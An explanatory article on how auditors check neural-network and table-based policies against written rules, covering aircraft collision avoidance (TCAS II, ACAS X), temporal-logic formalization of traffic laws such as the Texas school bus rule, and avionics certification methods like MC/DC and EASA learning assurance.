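# Auditing learned policies against rules written for explicit decision logic

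## Written rules, explicit decision logic and learned policies

Auditing a learned policy against a written rule means gathering evidence on whether a system that got its behavior from training does what the rule requires. Many safety rules assume that programmers have written out every decision in the software as conditions and actions. An inspector can read such a program, find the lines that carry out a given rule and check them. A trained model has no such lines because its behavior depends on thousands or billions of numbers, and usually no single number corresponds to any clause of the rule. Regulators therefore have to examine records of how developers built the model, its performance in clinics and on test cases, mathematical proofs, separate programs that check it while it runs, its internal workings, and incidents in the field.

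### Basic terms

Explicit decision logic is a set of conditions and actions that people have written in readable form, whether as code, pseudocode (an informal notation that resembles code) or a procedure for staff. A policy is any mapping from situations to actions. In a learned policy, the details of that mapping come from training and are stored as numerical weights. The specification is the statement of required behavior that an auditor judges the system against. It can be a statute, an engineering requirement or a reference program whose answers count as correct by definition.

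The operational design domain is the range of conditions for which designers intend a system and regulators approve it. Engineers define it in different ways. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) defines the domain of an experimental collision avoidance system by the ranges of its inputs, such as a distance of 0 to 56,000 feet to the other aircraft. Other work it cites also includes weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. An auditor needs to know which definition applies, because a finding that a system always obeys a rule holds only inside the domain. If the domain is defined only by input ranges, the finding doesn't account for a pilot who reacts slowly.

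A neural network is a function built from layers of simple arithmetic units. The inputs are numbers that describe the situation, such as the distance and bearing of another aircraft. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. In the networks of interest here the unit then applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x): a negative sum becomes zero and a positive sum passes through unchanged. The next layer does the same with those results. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write the step from one layer to the next as

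xᵢ₊₁ = ReLU(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ)

where W holds the weights and b the biases. The last layer omits the ReLU and gives one score for each possible action, and the system takes the action with the highest score. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them little by little to shrink a loss, which measures how far the scores are from their targets. One of Julian and Kochenderfer's networks has three inputs, five hidden layers of 25 units and nine outputs. That comes to 2,934 weights and biases, which is tiny by current standards and already far too many to read as a rule.

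### One rule in two forms

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which warns pilots of an impending collision. As Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, describes it, the logic estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest and compares it with a threshold that runs from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude. It also applies thresholds to the expected horizontal and vertical distances at that moment. Reduced to a single altitude band, and with round figures for the two distances, the rule looks like this:

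```
IF   time_to_closest_approach < 35 s
AND  horizontal_miss < 6000 ft
AND  vertical_miss   < 600 ft
THEN alert
ELSE no alert
```

An inspector can compare each threshold with the requirement, and a tester can choose values on either side of it.

The same rule is also a shape. With time, horizontal miss and vertical miss as the three axes of a space, the situations that call for an alert fill a box, and the three thresholds are its walls. A network can approximate the box without containing any statement of it. Here is one with hand-picked weights, where t is the time in seconds and h and v are the two miss distances in feet:

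```
a = ReLU(35 − t) − ReLU(34 − t)
b = ReLU((6000 − h)/100) − ReLU((5900 − h)/100)
c = ReLU((600 − v)/10) − ReLU((590 − v)/10)
score = ReLU(a + b + c − 2)      alert if score > 0.5
```

The quantity a is 0 above 35 seconds and 1 below 34 seconds, and changes linearly in between; b and c are defined the same way for the two distances. Deep inside the box, all three equal 1 and the score is 1. At 34.8 seconds, with both distances small, a and the score are both 0.2, so the network gives no alert even though the rule requires one. At 34.3 seconds and 5,930 feet, a and b are both 0.7 and the score is 0.4, so there is again no alert, although there would be one if either a or b were 0.7 and the other were 1. The region where the network alerts is therefore the box with its walls moved slightly inward and its edges cut off.

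Different weights could reproduce the box exactly, but training only reduces the average error over examples and has no step that places a boundary at 35 seconds. A trained network's errors can also occur far from the box's boundaries. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen removed connections from a collision avoidance network. Its advisories changed at scattered points across the whole range of situations, because a weight in an early layer affects everything after it.

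### What compliance can mean

In the strictest sense, a policy complies if it takes the right action for every input in the operational design domain. Christensen and colleagues require this of their collision avoidance networks, which must match a reference table in every state on its grid, and they point out that this is strictly stronger than a target for average accuracy. A single counterexample refutes compliance in this sense. Ordinary testing can find a counterexample but cannot show that none exists, unless there are few enough inputs to try them all. Mathematical proof can establish compliance, as can comparison with the reference in every case. A run-time monitor can enforce it for the network and monitor together, within the limits of what the monitor checks.

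A regulator may ask only that violations be rarer than a stated rate. Tests on representative samples, clinical studies and incident records can all provide evidence about that rate. Whether the network meets the limit depends on which situations occur in real traffic as well as on the size of the network's errors. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) attributes 51 percent of the TCAS advisories recorded in the United States over several years to aircraft flying under visual conditions with 500 feet of vertical separation. A decision boundary misplaced by a few feet near that separation would produce many more wrong decisions than the same error where aircraft rarely fly.

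Compliance can also mean that the system takes the right action because it represents the rule's conditions. Suppose that every intruder in a network's training data approached head-on at the same closing speed. Distance would then predict time exactly, and a network that had learned only distance could be right on every input in that domain, but it would alert too late for a faster intruder. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is the most direct way to investigate this, and experiments that vary one condition while holding the others fixed give indirect evidence. Representing the conditions does not guarantee the right action, though. The hand-built network above has a separate term for each of the three conditions and still misses alerts at the margins.

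Development records for explicit logic can link each requirement to the code that implements it, which is strong evidence that the program acts on the rule's own conditions. For a learned policy, they document data, training and tests. These records affect how far an auditor can trust the other evidence, but they don't establish compliance in any of the three senses.

### From TCAS II to ACAS X

Aircraft collision avoidance has already moved once from written rules to explicit decision logic. A midair collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978, and another over Cerritos, California, killed 82 in 1986. The second led Congress to mandate TCAS. TCAS II has been required on certain commercial aircraft since 1993, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation for the US National Transportation Safety Board.

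The broad steps of TCAS II are simple. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if the aircraft will soon pass too close, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough separation. The pilot receives the result as a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb. The complexity comes from the many further rules for sensor error, unusual pilot responses, changes of advisory and encounters with several aircraft. Kochenderfer and colleagues print a fragment of the pseudocode, in which a nested condition tests two quantities against a threshold named G.ZTHR and sets a flag named ZHIT. Stroeve counts 744 pages of state charts in the volume of the standard that defines the logic in detail.

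Anyone could in principle read the TCAS pseudocode, but few people could predict the effect of changing it. Michael Castle, an engineer advising the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a 2014 safety forum that "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode" (Rosenkrans, 2014, *ACAS X*). The logic also had a serious gap, even though it was readable. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb descended instead, on a controller's instruction, and the logic did not reverse the other aircraft's advisory. The two aircraft collided. A later modification dealt with that situation, but Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that general robustness required a different design.

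That design is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X. Its developers did not write rules for choosing advisories. They wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots move, together with a list of costs: a very large one for a near midair collision and small ones for alerting the pilot or reversing an advisory. Castle's illustration put the near collision at −1 and an alert at −0.01, with a reward of 0.0001 for declaring the conflict over. Such a model is a Markov decision process, and a method called dynamic programming solves it. The method divides the possible encounters into a grid of states and computes a score Q for each action a in each state s:

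Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward or cost, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum over the actions available there. In the collision problem, the computation can start at the moment of possible impact, where the costs are known, and work backward one time step at a time to produce a lookup table. Once a second, the aircraft estimates its state, looks up the scores and takes the best action. In Castle's example, not alerting had a cost of 0.8 and leveling off had a cost of 0.1, so the system chose to level off.

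No one had written rules for some of the resulting behavior. In a simplified version of the table, Kochenderfer and colleagues found a small notch in the alerting region: when an intruder is at almost the same altitude, the best action can be to wait and see which aircraft ends up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. In simulation, ACAS X cut collision risk by 47 percent and the overall alert rate by 40 percent compared with TCAS. It also issued 38 percent more advisories on approaches to parallel runways, a procedure the designers had not modeled. The table's quality depends on the quality of the model and cost function used to compute it.

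Computed numbers had thus replaced hand-written rules for choosing an advisory before any neural network was involved. A table has no branches to read. An inspector can still look up what it prescribes in any state on the grid, but finding out why is harder. According to Stroeve, the standard for ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, has 362 algorithms across 489 pages to accompany 80 megabytes of table data. The standard for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, has 582 algorithms and 5 gigabytes of data. Both standards omit the decision model and reward function that produced the numbers.

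Adoption of ACAS Xa has been slow. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), confirmed that the system satisfies US operating rules but said that nobody had yet received or applied for an equipment approval under the standard then in force. A bill described in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would begin the process of requiring ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS.

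### Compressing the table

Researchers turned to neural networks because avionics had too little memory for the score tables of ACAS Xu. Julian and colleagues report that dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores for the system's horizontal maneuvers. Dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly cut this by a factor of 180, to a little over 2 gigabytes for 120 million states with five scores each. Older avionics could comfortably hold about 120 megabytes, and certifying new computer hardware is slow and expensive. Newer equipment has not closed the gap, since Christensen and colleagues report 512 megabytes for the latest variants of one flight management computer.

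Julian and colleagues also tried decision trees, which are chains of threshold tests and so are closer to explicit logic. Trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different action from the table in more than 6 percent of states, and trees that size were too large for a person to read. A single neural network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table in 2.02 percent of states. Agreement was lower for turning advisories. Even after the researchers changed the loss to penalize errors that would alter the chosen action, the network kept only 90 to 94 percent of the table's turning advisories.

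If the network must choose the same action as the table in every state, it fails about 2.4 million times. Yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters, it had fewer near midair collisions than the table, 1.27 per 10,000 against 1.55. Julian and colleagues attribute such gains to the network's smooth interpolation between grid points, where the table uses the nearest one. The network was also 50 times slower, so they replaced it with 45 smaller ones. The first set had 1.85 near midair collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.47 for an updated table. Changes to the training lowered the rate to 1.45, which is too close to the table's to be a clear improvement, and the system reversed its advisories slightly more often than the table did.

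Published compression ratios can be misleading when a network omits inputs that the original table includes. For VerticalCAS, an open-source system modeled on early ACAS Xa, Julian and Kochenderfer report a reduction from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes, a factor of roughly 12,000, with the networks giving the correct advisory 94.9 percent of the time. Their networks omit the intruder's vertical rate, which takes 39 values in the table. Compared with a table for level intruders only, the reduction is a factor of roughly 300.

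Neural networks that compress ACAS X's tables are still at the research stage. The standards, as Stroeve describes them, specify lookup tables, although Bianco writes in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that onboard versions compress them with neural networks. In 2018, Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics "unprecedented". Researchers have since proved safety properties of such networks and paired the networks with stored corrections, mostly on simplified systems. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the systems they compress as proofs of concept, with state spaces up to 10,000 times smaller than those of the full specifications.

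## Translating a written rule into a checkable condition

A rule has to become a condition that a computer can evaluate before anyone can test a system against it, prove that the system obeys it or monitor compliance in operation. In collision avoidance, engineers did most of this work when they wrote the standard, because the TCAS alerting rule is already a set of thresholds on time and distance. But legislators wrote traffic law for people, who can recognize a school bus and judge roughly how close is too close. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) divides the translation into codification, which gives the rule a logical form, and concretization, which defines each predicate.

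### The Texas school bus rule

Section 545.066 of the Texas *Transportation Code* applies to a driver on a highway who approaches, from either direction, a school bus stopped there to pick up or drop off a student. If the bus's visual signal is operating, the driver must stop before reaching the bus and "may not proceed until" the bus starts moving again, the bus driver signals the driver to go on, or the visual signal stops operating.

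The rule has two exceptions, both for highways with separate roadways. A driver need not stop for a bus on a different roadway. On a controlled-access highway, a driver also need not stop for a bus in a loading zone that is part of the highway or next to it, if pedestrians may not cross there. Roadways count as separate only if they have between them a space closed to vehicles, a physical barrier or a clearly indicated dividing section built to impede traffic. A left turn lane alone does not make them separate.

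These conditions translate into predicates fairly directly:

```
exempt  = separate_roadways AND (bus_on_other_roadway OR
          (controlled_access AND in_loading_zone AND no_crossing))
duty    = approaching AND bus_stopped AND for_student
          AND signal_on AND NOT exempt
release = NOT bus_stopped OR waved_on OR NOT signal_on
```

Each predicate is true or false at a given moment, but the rule also depends on the order of events. Temporal logic adds operators for this. An auditor evaluates a formula over a trace, which is a record of the predicates at successive moments. G A means that A is always true from now on, and F A that A is true now or at some later moment. A U B, read "A until B", means that B eventually happens and A stays true up to then. A W B, the "weak until", is the same except that B may never happen, in which case A must stay true throughout. The arrow means "if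 … then". The school bus rule becomes two formulas:

```
G( duty → (NOT reached_bus W (stopped OR release)) )
G( (duty AND stopped) → (stopped W release) )
```

The first requires that, whenever the duty applies, the car does not reach the bus until it has stopped or a release has occurred. The second requires a stopped car to stay where it is until a release.

With the ordinary "until", a recording that ended while children were still boarding would count as a violation, even though the driver had waited properly. The paper on *NeuroSTAR*, a system that uses language models to formalize Virginia's driving code, gives a formula with the weak form for the similar duty to pull over for an emergency vehicle (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026). The predicate waved_on has to mean that the bus driver has signaled this driver at some point since the bus stopped. If it were true only during the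 gesture, the duty would return as soon as the bus driver's hand went down, and the first formula would require the car to stop a second time.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses the order of events but not their duration in seconds. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to the operators, so that G[0, 3 s] stopped means "stopped for the next three seconds". Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke chose MTL for this reason in *TR2MTL* (2024), which used a language model to translate traffic rules.

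### Robustness scores

A formula in LTL or MTL is either true or false of a trace. Signal temporal logic, or STL, applies the same operators to measured quantities and can also give a robustness score, which is the margin by which the trace satisfies or violates the formula. A positive score means that the rule holds and a negative score means a violation. The computation follows the structure of the formula:

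```
score(gap ≥ 30 m) = gap − 30 m
score(NOT A)      = −score(A)
score(A AND B)    = the smaller of the two scores
score(A OR B)     = the larger of the two scores
score(G A)        = the lowest score of A over time
score(F A)        = the highest score of A over time
```

To score A U B ("A until B"), the computer calculates a value for each moment at which B could occur: the smaller of B's score at that moment and A's lowest score before it. The largest of these values is the score for A U B.

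Suppose that a car must always keep a gap of at least 30 m, and that the measured gaps are 42, 35 and 28 m. The margins are 12, 5 and −2 m. The score is the lowest margin, −2 m, so the car violates the rule by 2 m. If the rule required a 30 m gap only at some point, the score would be the highest margin, 12 m. If the sensor error can be as large as 3 m, a score of −2 m does not establish a violation.

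*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) uses robustness to turn legal rules into numbers for a motion planner, scoring each rule separately for every other vehicle. Test programs can also use the score to search for violations, since a falling score means the search is getting closer to one.

The robustness score measures only the worst moment of a drive. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) suggest another measure for a 45 km/h speed limit: the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. Suppose one drive spends 10 seconds above the limit and peaks at 50 km/h, while another spends 2 seconds above it and peaks at 55. The second drive is worse by robustness score (−10 km/h against −5), but the first is worse by the other measure (50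 against 20). Either measure detects both violations, but an auditor who wants to rank them has to choose which measure to use.

Some predicates have no natural margin. A bus's signal is on or off, so any number an engineer assigns to it is arbitrary. In a formula that mixes such predicates with distances, the sign of the score still shows whether the car complied, but the score's size may mean little.

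### How often human drivers break the formalized rules

The most detailed formalizations come from a group at the Technical University of Munich. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues worked from German traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They first restated each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, then defined the predicates and combined them into MTL formulas. Their safe-distance rule roughly requires a vehicle to always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane that did not cut in during the last 3 seconds.

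The formulas for the traffic rules were run on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone footage of German highways. Each recording lasted several seconds. In these recordings, 62.92 percent of the vehicles kept a safe distance throughout, and 77.92 percent met the speed rule. Only 36.56 percent obeyed every rule in the evaluation.

These figures may mean that most drivers really do break the law within a few seconds, in which case a policy trained to imitate them will learn to break it too. Or the formulas may be stricter than the law as police and courts apply it. The data are not enough to tell which is true, because no court has judged the same recordings. The safe-distance formula was lenient, though, in assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer better than a person. A longer reaction time would have increased the required distance and lowered compliance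 further.

High compliance figures also need checking, because a rule that never applied counts as obeyed. An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a car that never meets a school bus satisfies the Texas rule. Every vehicle in the recordings obeyed the rules on stopping, on U-turns and reversing, and on clearing a lane for emergency vehicles, but none of them stopped, turned around or reversed, and the situation that calls for an emergency lane never arose. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the condition applied as well as how often the system complied.

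The group's later work on intersections has the same problem. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff found that about 90 percent of vehicles at two German intersections complied with the stop-line rule, but most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so counted as obeying the rule. If a quarter of the vehicles had faced the sign, a 10 percent violation rate overall would mean that 40 percent of those drivers broke the rule. Many of the violators rolled slowly over the line, and others stopped on it or just past it.

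### Vague terms

German law does not give the safe distance as a single number. The interstate study computes it from the speeds of the following car (v) and the car ahead (u), their maximum braking rates a and b, and the follower's reaction time t:

safe distance = v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + vt

The study set the follower's braking, a, to 10 m/s², the leader's braking, b, to 10.5 m/s² and the follower's reaction time, t, to 0.3 s. If both cars are traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 m. If the follower can brake at only 8 m/s² and takes 1 s to react, the required distance is about 43 m. A car following at 25 m is therefore safe under the first set of values and unsafe under the second, although the wording of the law and the logical formula are the same.

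The auditor also has to choose an equation. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) formalizes the corresponding rule of the UK Highway Code by multiplying a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle. This leaves out the distance the car ahead covers while braking. With the German study's braking and reaction figures, the full stopping distance at 30 m/s would be 54 m, nearly five times the result of that study's equation. Because only the largest factor counts, fog on a wet road requires no more distance than the worse of the two conditions alone.

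Even a word like "stop" has to be given numerical thresholds before it can be checked. In the intersection study, a car counts as stationary below 0.1 m/s and must wait for 3 seconds, so a driver who stops completely for 2 seconds breaks the formalized rule. The Texas section sets no minimum duration and does not define "proceed". A driver who stops 40 m short of a bus and then creeps forward 10 m violates the second school bus formula, but a judge might find that the driver had not yet "proceeded".

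### Conflicting rules and tacit exceptions

Suppose a school bus turns on its signal when a car traveling at 30 mph is 5 m away. The car cannot stop in time, and few people would blame its driver, but the first school bus formula counts this as a violation because the Texas rule has no exception for it. The intersection study handles a similar problem at yellow lights by requiring a car to stop only if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². At that rate, a car at 30 mph needs about 22 m to stop, even with no reaction time. Someone formalizing the Texas rule could add the same condition to the duty to stop, but the law as written does not include it.

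Courts have supplied many exceptions of this kind, some very specific. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) lists twenty rules that German courts derived from one road marking, the solid white line. One rule forbids a vehicle's cargo to project over the line. Another permits it if the cargo is properly stowed, would otherwise endanger traffic on the right, and does not endanger oncoming traffic. A third allows a driver to cross the line "only in exceptional cases", which leaves the exceptions undefined.

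Rules can also conflict. Censi and colleagues proposed handling this with a rulebook, a set of rules ordered by priority. Each rule is a function that assigns zero to an outcome that complies and larger numbers to worse violations. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. In their example, a self-driving car is moving too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The car crosses because the rule against collisions has higher priority than the rule against crossing the line.

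A rulebook need not rank every rule against every other. For example, a car can squeeze past an obstacle within its lane or give it more room by crossing the lane boundary. If the rulebook does not rank lane keeping against clearance, neither path is better under the rules, and the developer may choose. Two cars could then behave differently in the same situation and both comply, so an auditor could not treat either car's behavior as the only right answer.

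Published priority orders differ. *DriveCombo* (2026), a test of how models handle combinations of traffic rules, puts pedestrian safety first, followed by emergency vehicles, instructions from people on the scene, traffic lights, signs and road markings. Defensive driving and emergency exceptions come last. In the double-line example, the car should cross the line to avoid a pedestrian under both this order and the rulebook. It should also cross to avoid a fallen crate under the rulebook, but not under *DriveCombo*'s order, which places road markings above defensive driving.

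People don't fully agree on priorities either. *ScenicRules* (2026) compares a formal rulebook with human preferences between pairs of driving paths and finds that they disagree in about 20 percent of cases. The typical annotator agreed with the group's preference only about 84 percent of the time, so much of the 20 percent may come from disagreement among people. Rulebooks fitted to particular scenarios matched human preferences better than a single general one, but a regulator would have to review each additional rulebook separately.

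### Translation by language models

Writing these formulas by hand is slow, and legislatures keep changing the law, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to translate the twenty German solid-line rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. With worked examples in its prompt, the model translated 12 rules correctly from the original wording and 11 from a more regular form of English. A prompt that made it identify the parts of each rule and describe the road scene before translating raised the number to 15. The model often wrote a predicate such as safe_distance without defining the distance. It also tended to turn instructions like "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions, partly because ordinary Prolog has no temporal operators.

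Saha and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 108 sections of the Virginia driving code that average 273 words. They ran two language models at two settings each to produce four formulas per section. All four formulas had the same meaning for only 25 percent of the sections, compared with 86.7 percent of a standard set of robot instructions that average 9 words. Their system then found a sequence of events for which the formulas gave different verdicts, asked a model which verdict fit the text, and had the models revise their formulas. After several rounds, the formulas converged for 107 sections, though in one case the resulting formula was trivially true.

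For the remaining 106 formulas, the researchers took one of the shortest sequences of events that violated each formula and asked human raters whether it really broke the law. The raters said it did in 89 cases, or 83.9 percent. This check can catch a formula that forbids something lawful, if the chosen sequence shows it, but not a formula that forbids too little. For example, Virginia's aggressive driving law covers speeding, following too closely and several other acts, but the system reduced it to "never drive aggressively", with aggressive driving as a single predicate. The list of 352 predicates, which another language model had generated, had no separate entries for those acts. The researchers name such gaps as the main limitation.

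Errors that make a formula too permissive are especially serious in an audit, because the system then passes when it should fail. Among the failed translations it examines, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports 32 cases of missing logic, 29 badly formed propositions and 23 formulas that could be true even when the system had violated the requirement. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that success rates fall as formulas get longer and their temporal operators are nested more deeply. Stronger models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they still cannot find the correct number for "safe distance" in a statute that does not contain one.

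### From the world to the sensors

The predicates of the Texas rule describe the world, but a car receives camera images and other sensor readings. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a school bus with its signal on. The difference is smaller for collision avoidance networks, because their inputs are already quantities such as distance and bearing. An engineer can state a property of those networks directly as a range of inputs and a required action.

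Some of the Texas predicates are hard even for a good vision system. School bus signals flash, so a single image may show a lamp while it is dark, and a system that judged each image separately could conclude that the signal had been turned off and the driver could go. The system may not be able to see whether the bus stopped to pick up or drop off a student. It may also need a map to tell whether a strip of paving counts as a divider or only as a turn lane.

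Much of the work on formalization avoids this problem. The Munich studies use drone footage, which shows vehicles from above. The intersection rules assume the car has a clear view and leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police signals. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) puts rules from the UK Highway Code into logical form, runs them on simulated road users, and leaves the connection to machine learning for future work.

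In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 automated driving systems on real roads, with other traffic added virtually, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations of Chinese law. Of these systems, 85 percent made illegal maneuvers across lane markings, and more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crosswalks. The researchers suggest that many systems represent other road users as physical objects without recording who has legal priority. Because the scenarios were deliberately difficult, the percentages do not estimate violation rates in ordinary traffic.

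The source of the predicates' values also affects what an audit can detect. If an auditor evaluates the school bus formulas on the car's own record of what it perceived, and the car failed to recognize the bus, the record never triggers the duty to stop, so the formulas evaluate to true and the audit reports compliance. An independent record, such as human labels on the video, avoids this error. Comparing the two records also shows whether the car missed the signal or detected it and drove on.

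### Choices hidden in human-written code

These difficulties also arise in systems with explicit decision logic. A programmer who codes the school bus rule by hand must choose a speed below which the car counts as stopped and decide how to treat a signal that comes on too late. The programmer may choose these values without asking a lawyer, and they become constants in the code. An inspector can read them, which is an advantage over a learned policy, but may not notice that they decide a legal question.

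Formalizing a rule exposes the choices made in interpreting it. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 driving rules with the condition and threshold for each. Readers can see from the list that the rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no behavior can violate, and that others measure similarity to a recorded human drive. They could not learn this from a total compliance score alone. Disagreement among language models can also help reviewers find passages that have more than one plausible reading.

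Zin and colleagues note that legal drafters often use terms such as "reasonable distance" deliberately, to leave room for judgment in different circumstances. Replacing such a term with a number shifts part of that judgment from the courts to whoever writes the specification, which raises the question of whether the writer's choices are legitimate. The plain-language versions of the Munich rules let lawyers object to the wording, but the braking rates and reaction time that decide many cases are in a separate list of parameters.

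## Evidence from the development record: avionics certification

Developers of aircraft software have to document which requirement each threshold or reaction time comes from, which lines of code use it and which tests check it. DO-178C, a 2011 standard, governs this work, and the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show that software meets their safety rules. Its methods assume that people wrote the logic, so they provide much weaker evidence about a learned policy. Both agencies have been working since the early 2020s on what to add to these methods.

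### Severity, traceability and coverage

Avionics certification requires more evidence when a failure could be worse. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* lists five classes of failure (catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect), which correspond to design assurance levels A through E. Each higher level has more objectives, and someone other than the person who did the work must do more of the checking.

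*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes four layers that developers link at level A: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. For example, a system requirement might be to warn pilots when another aircraft will soon pass too close. The high-level requirement would give the times and distances, the low-level requirement would describe the calculation in enough detail for a programmer to code it, and the source code would perform the calculation.

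An inspector can follow the links from requirements to code and tests to find any requirement that lacks either, and from code back to requirements to find any code that lacks a requirement. Such code counts against the developer even if it works correctly, because without a requirement, nobody has assessed whether it is safe.

Testers write their tests from the requirements, and a tool measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests run. Code that never runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nothing needs. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

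Suppose that a warning should sound when another aircraft is less than 35 seconds away (A) and either its expected vertical miss is under 600 feet (B) or it is not reporting its altitude (C). The decision in the code is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
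| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

Tests TTF and FTF differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A alone can change the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. A decision with ten conditions would typically need about 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

Full MC/DC does not prove that the decision is correct. If the programmer had misplaced the brackets and written "(A and B) or C", all four tests would still pass and would also achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. The faulty program would warn about every aircraft that does not report its altitude, however far away it is. A test with A false and C true would expose the mistake. So would a reviewer who compared the line with its requirement, which is easy because the line is short and the trace links the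 two directly.

### Why this fails for a network

Written as a program, the network arithmetic described earlier is also short:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit:
        total  = bias + sum of (weight × input)
        output = max(0, total)     (the last layer keeps the total)
choose the action with the highest score
```

Almost any input runs all of a neural network's code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage. The few decisions in the program, such as whether a total is above zero, will normally come out both ways in one run, because a network of any size has some units with totals above zero and some with totals below. If someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the coverage report would still show 100 percent, although the advisories would be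 useless.

The lookup tables of ACAS X already have part of this problem, since the code that fetches a score is short and running it does not check the scores. But each number in the table is the score of one action in one state, so an engineer can recompute it, whereas a single neural network weight does not correspond to a particular action or state.

Traceability fails at the same point. In a conventional design, engineers derive each lower-level requirement from the one above and can explain the connection. The FAA's roadmap describes these links as "broken" for a learned system, because the trained network replaces the lower-level requirements. Engineers can still trace the code to a description of the network and check that the aircraft holds exactly the right weights and biases, but they could not point to a requirement that explains the value of any one of them. The rule against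 untraced code is also much less useful, since an unwanted behavior in a network adds no code for an inspector to find.

A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from small differences between computers, so randomness is not the main obstacle. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, nevertheless refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems on the page for its AI working group, *WG-114*. The FAA's roadmap calls systems with fixed weights "learned" and distinguishes them from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service and which the agency treats as a research topic.

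### EASA's learning assurance

EASA responded by moving much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency said the main difficulty was guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on operational data not used in training. The new activities, which it called learning assurance, are meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, generalizes and is robust.

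Engineers often draw a conventional project as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of the code, the system and the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. Developers specify and collect data, train the model, and verify it against its requirements. They then implement the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.

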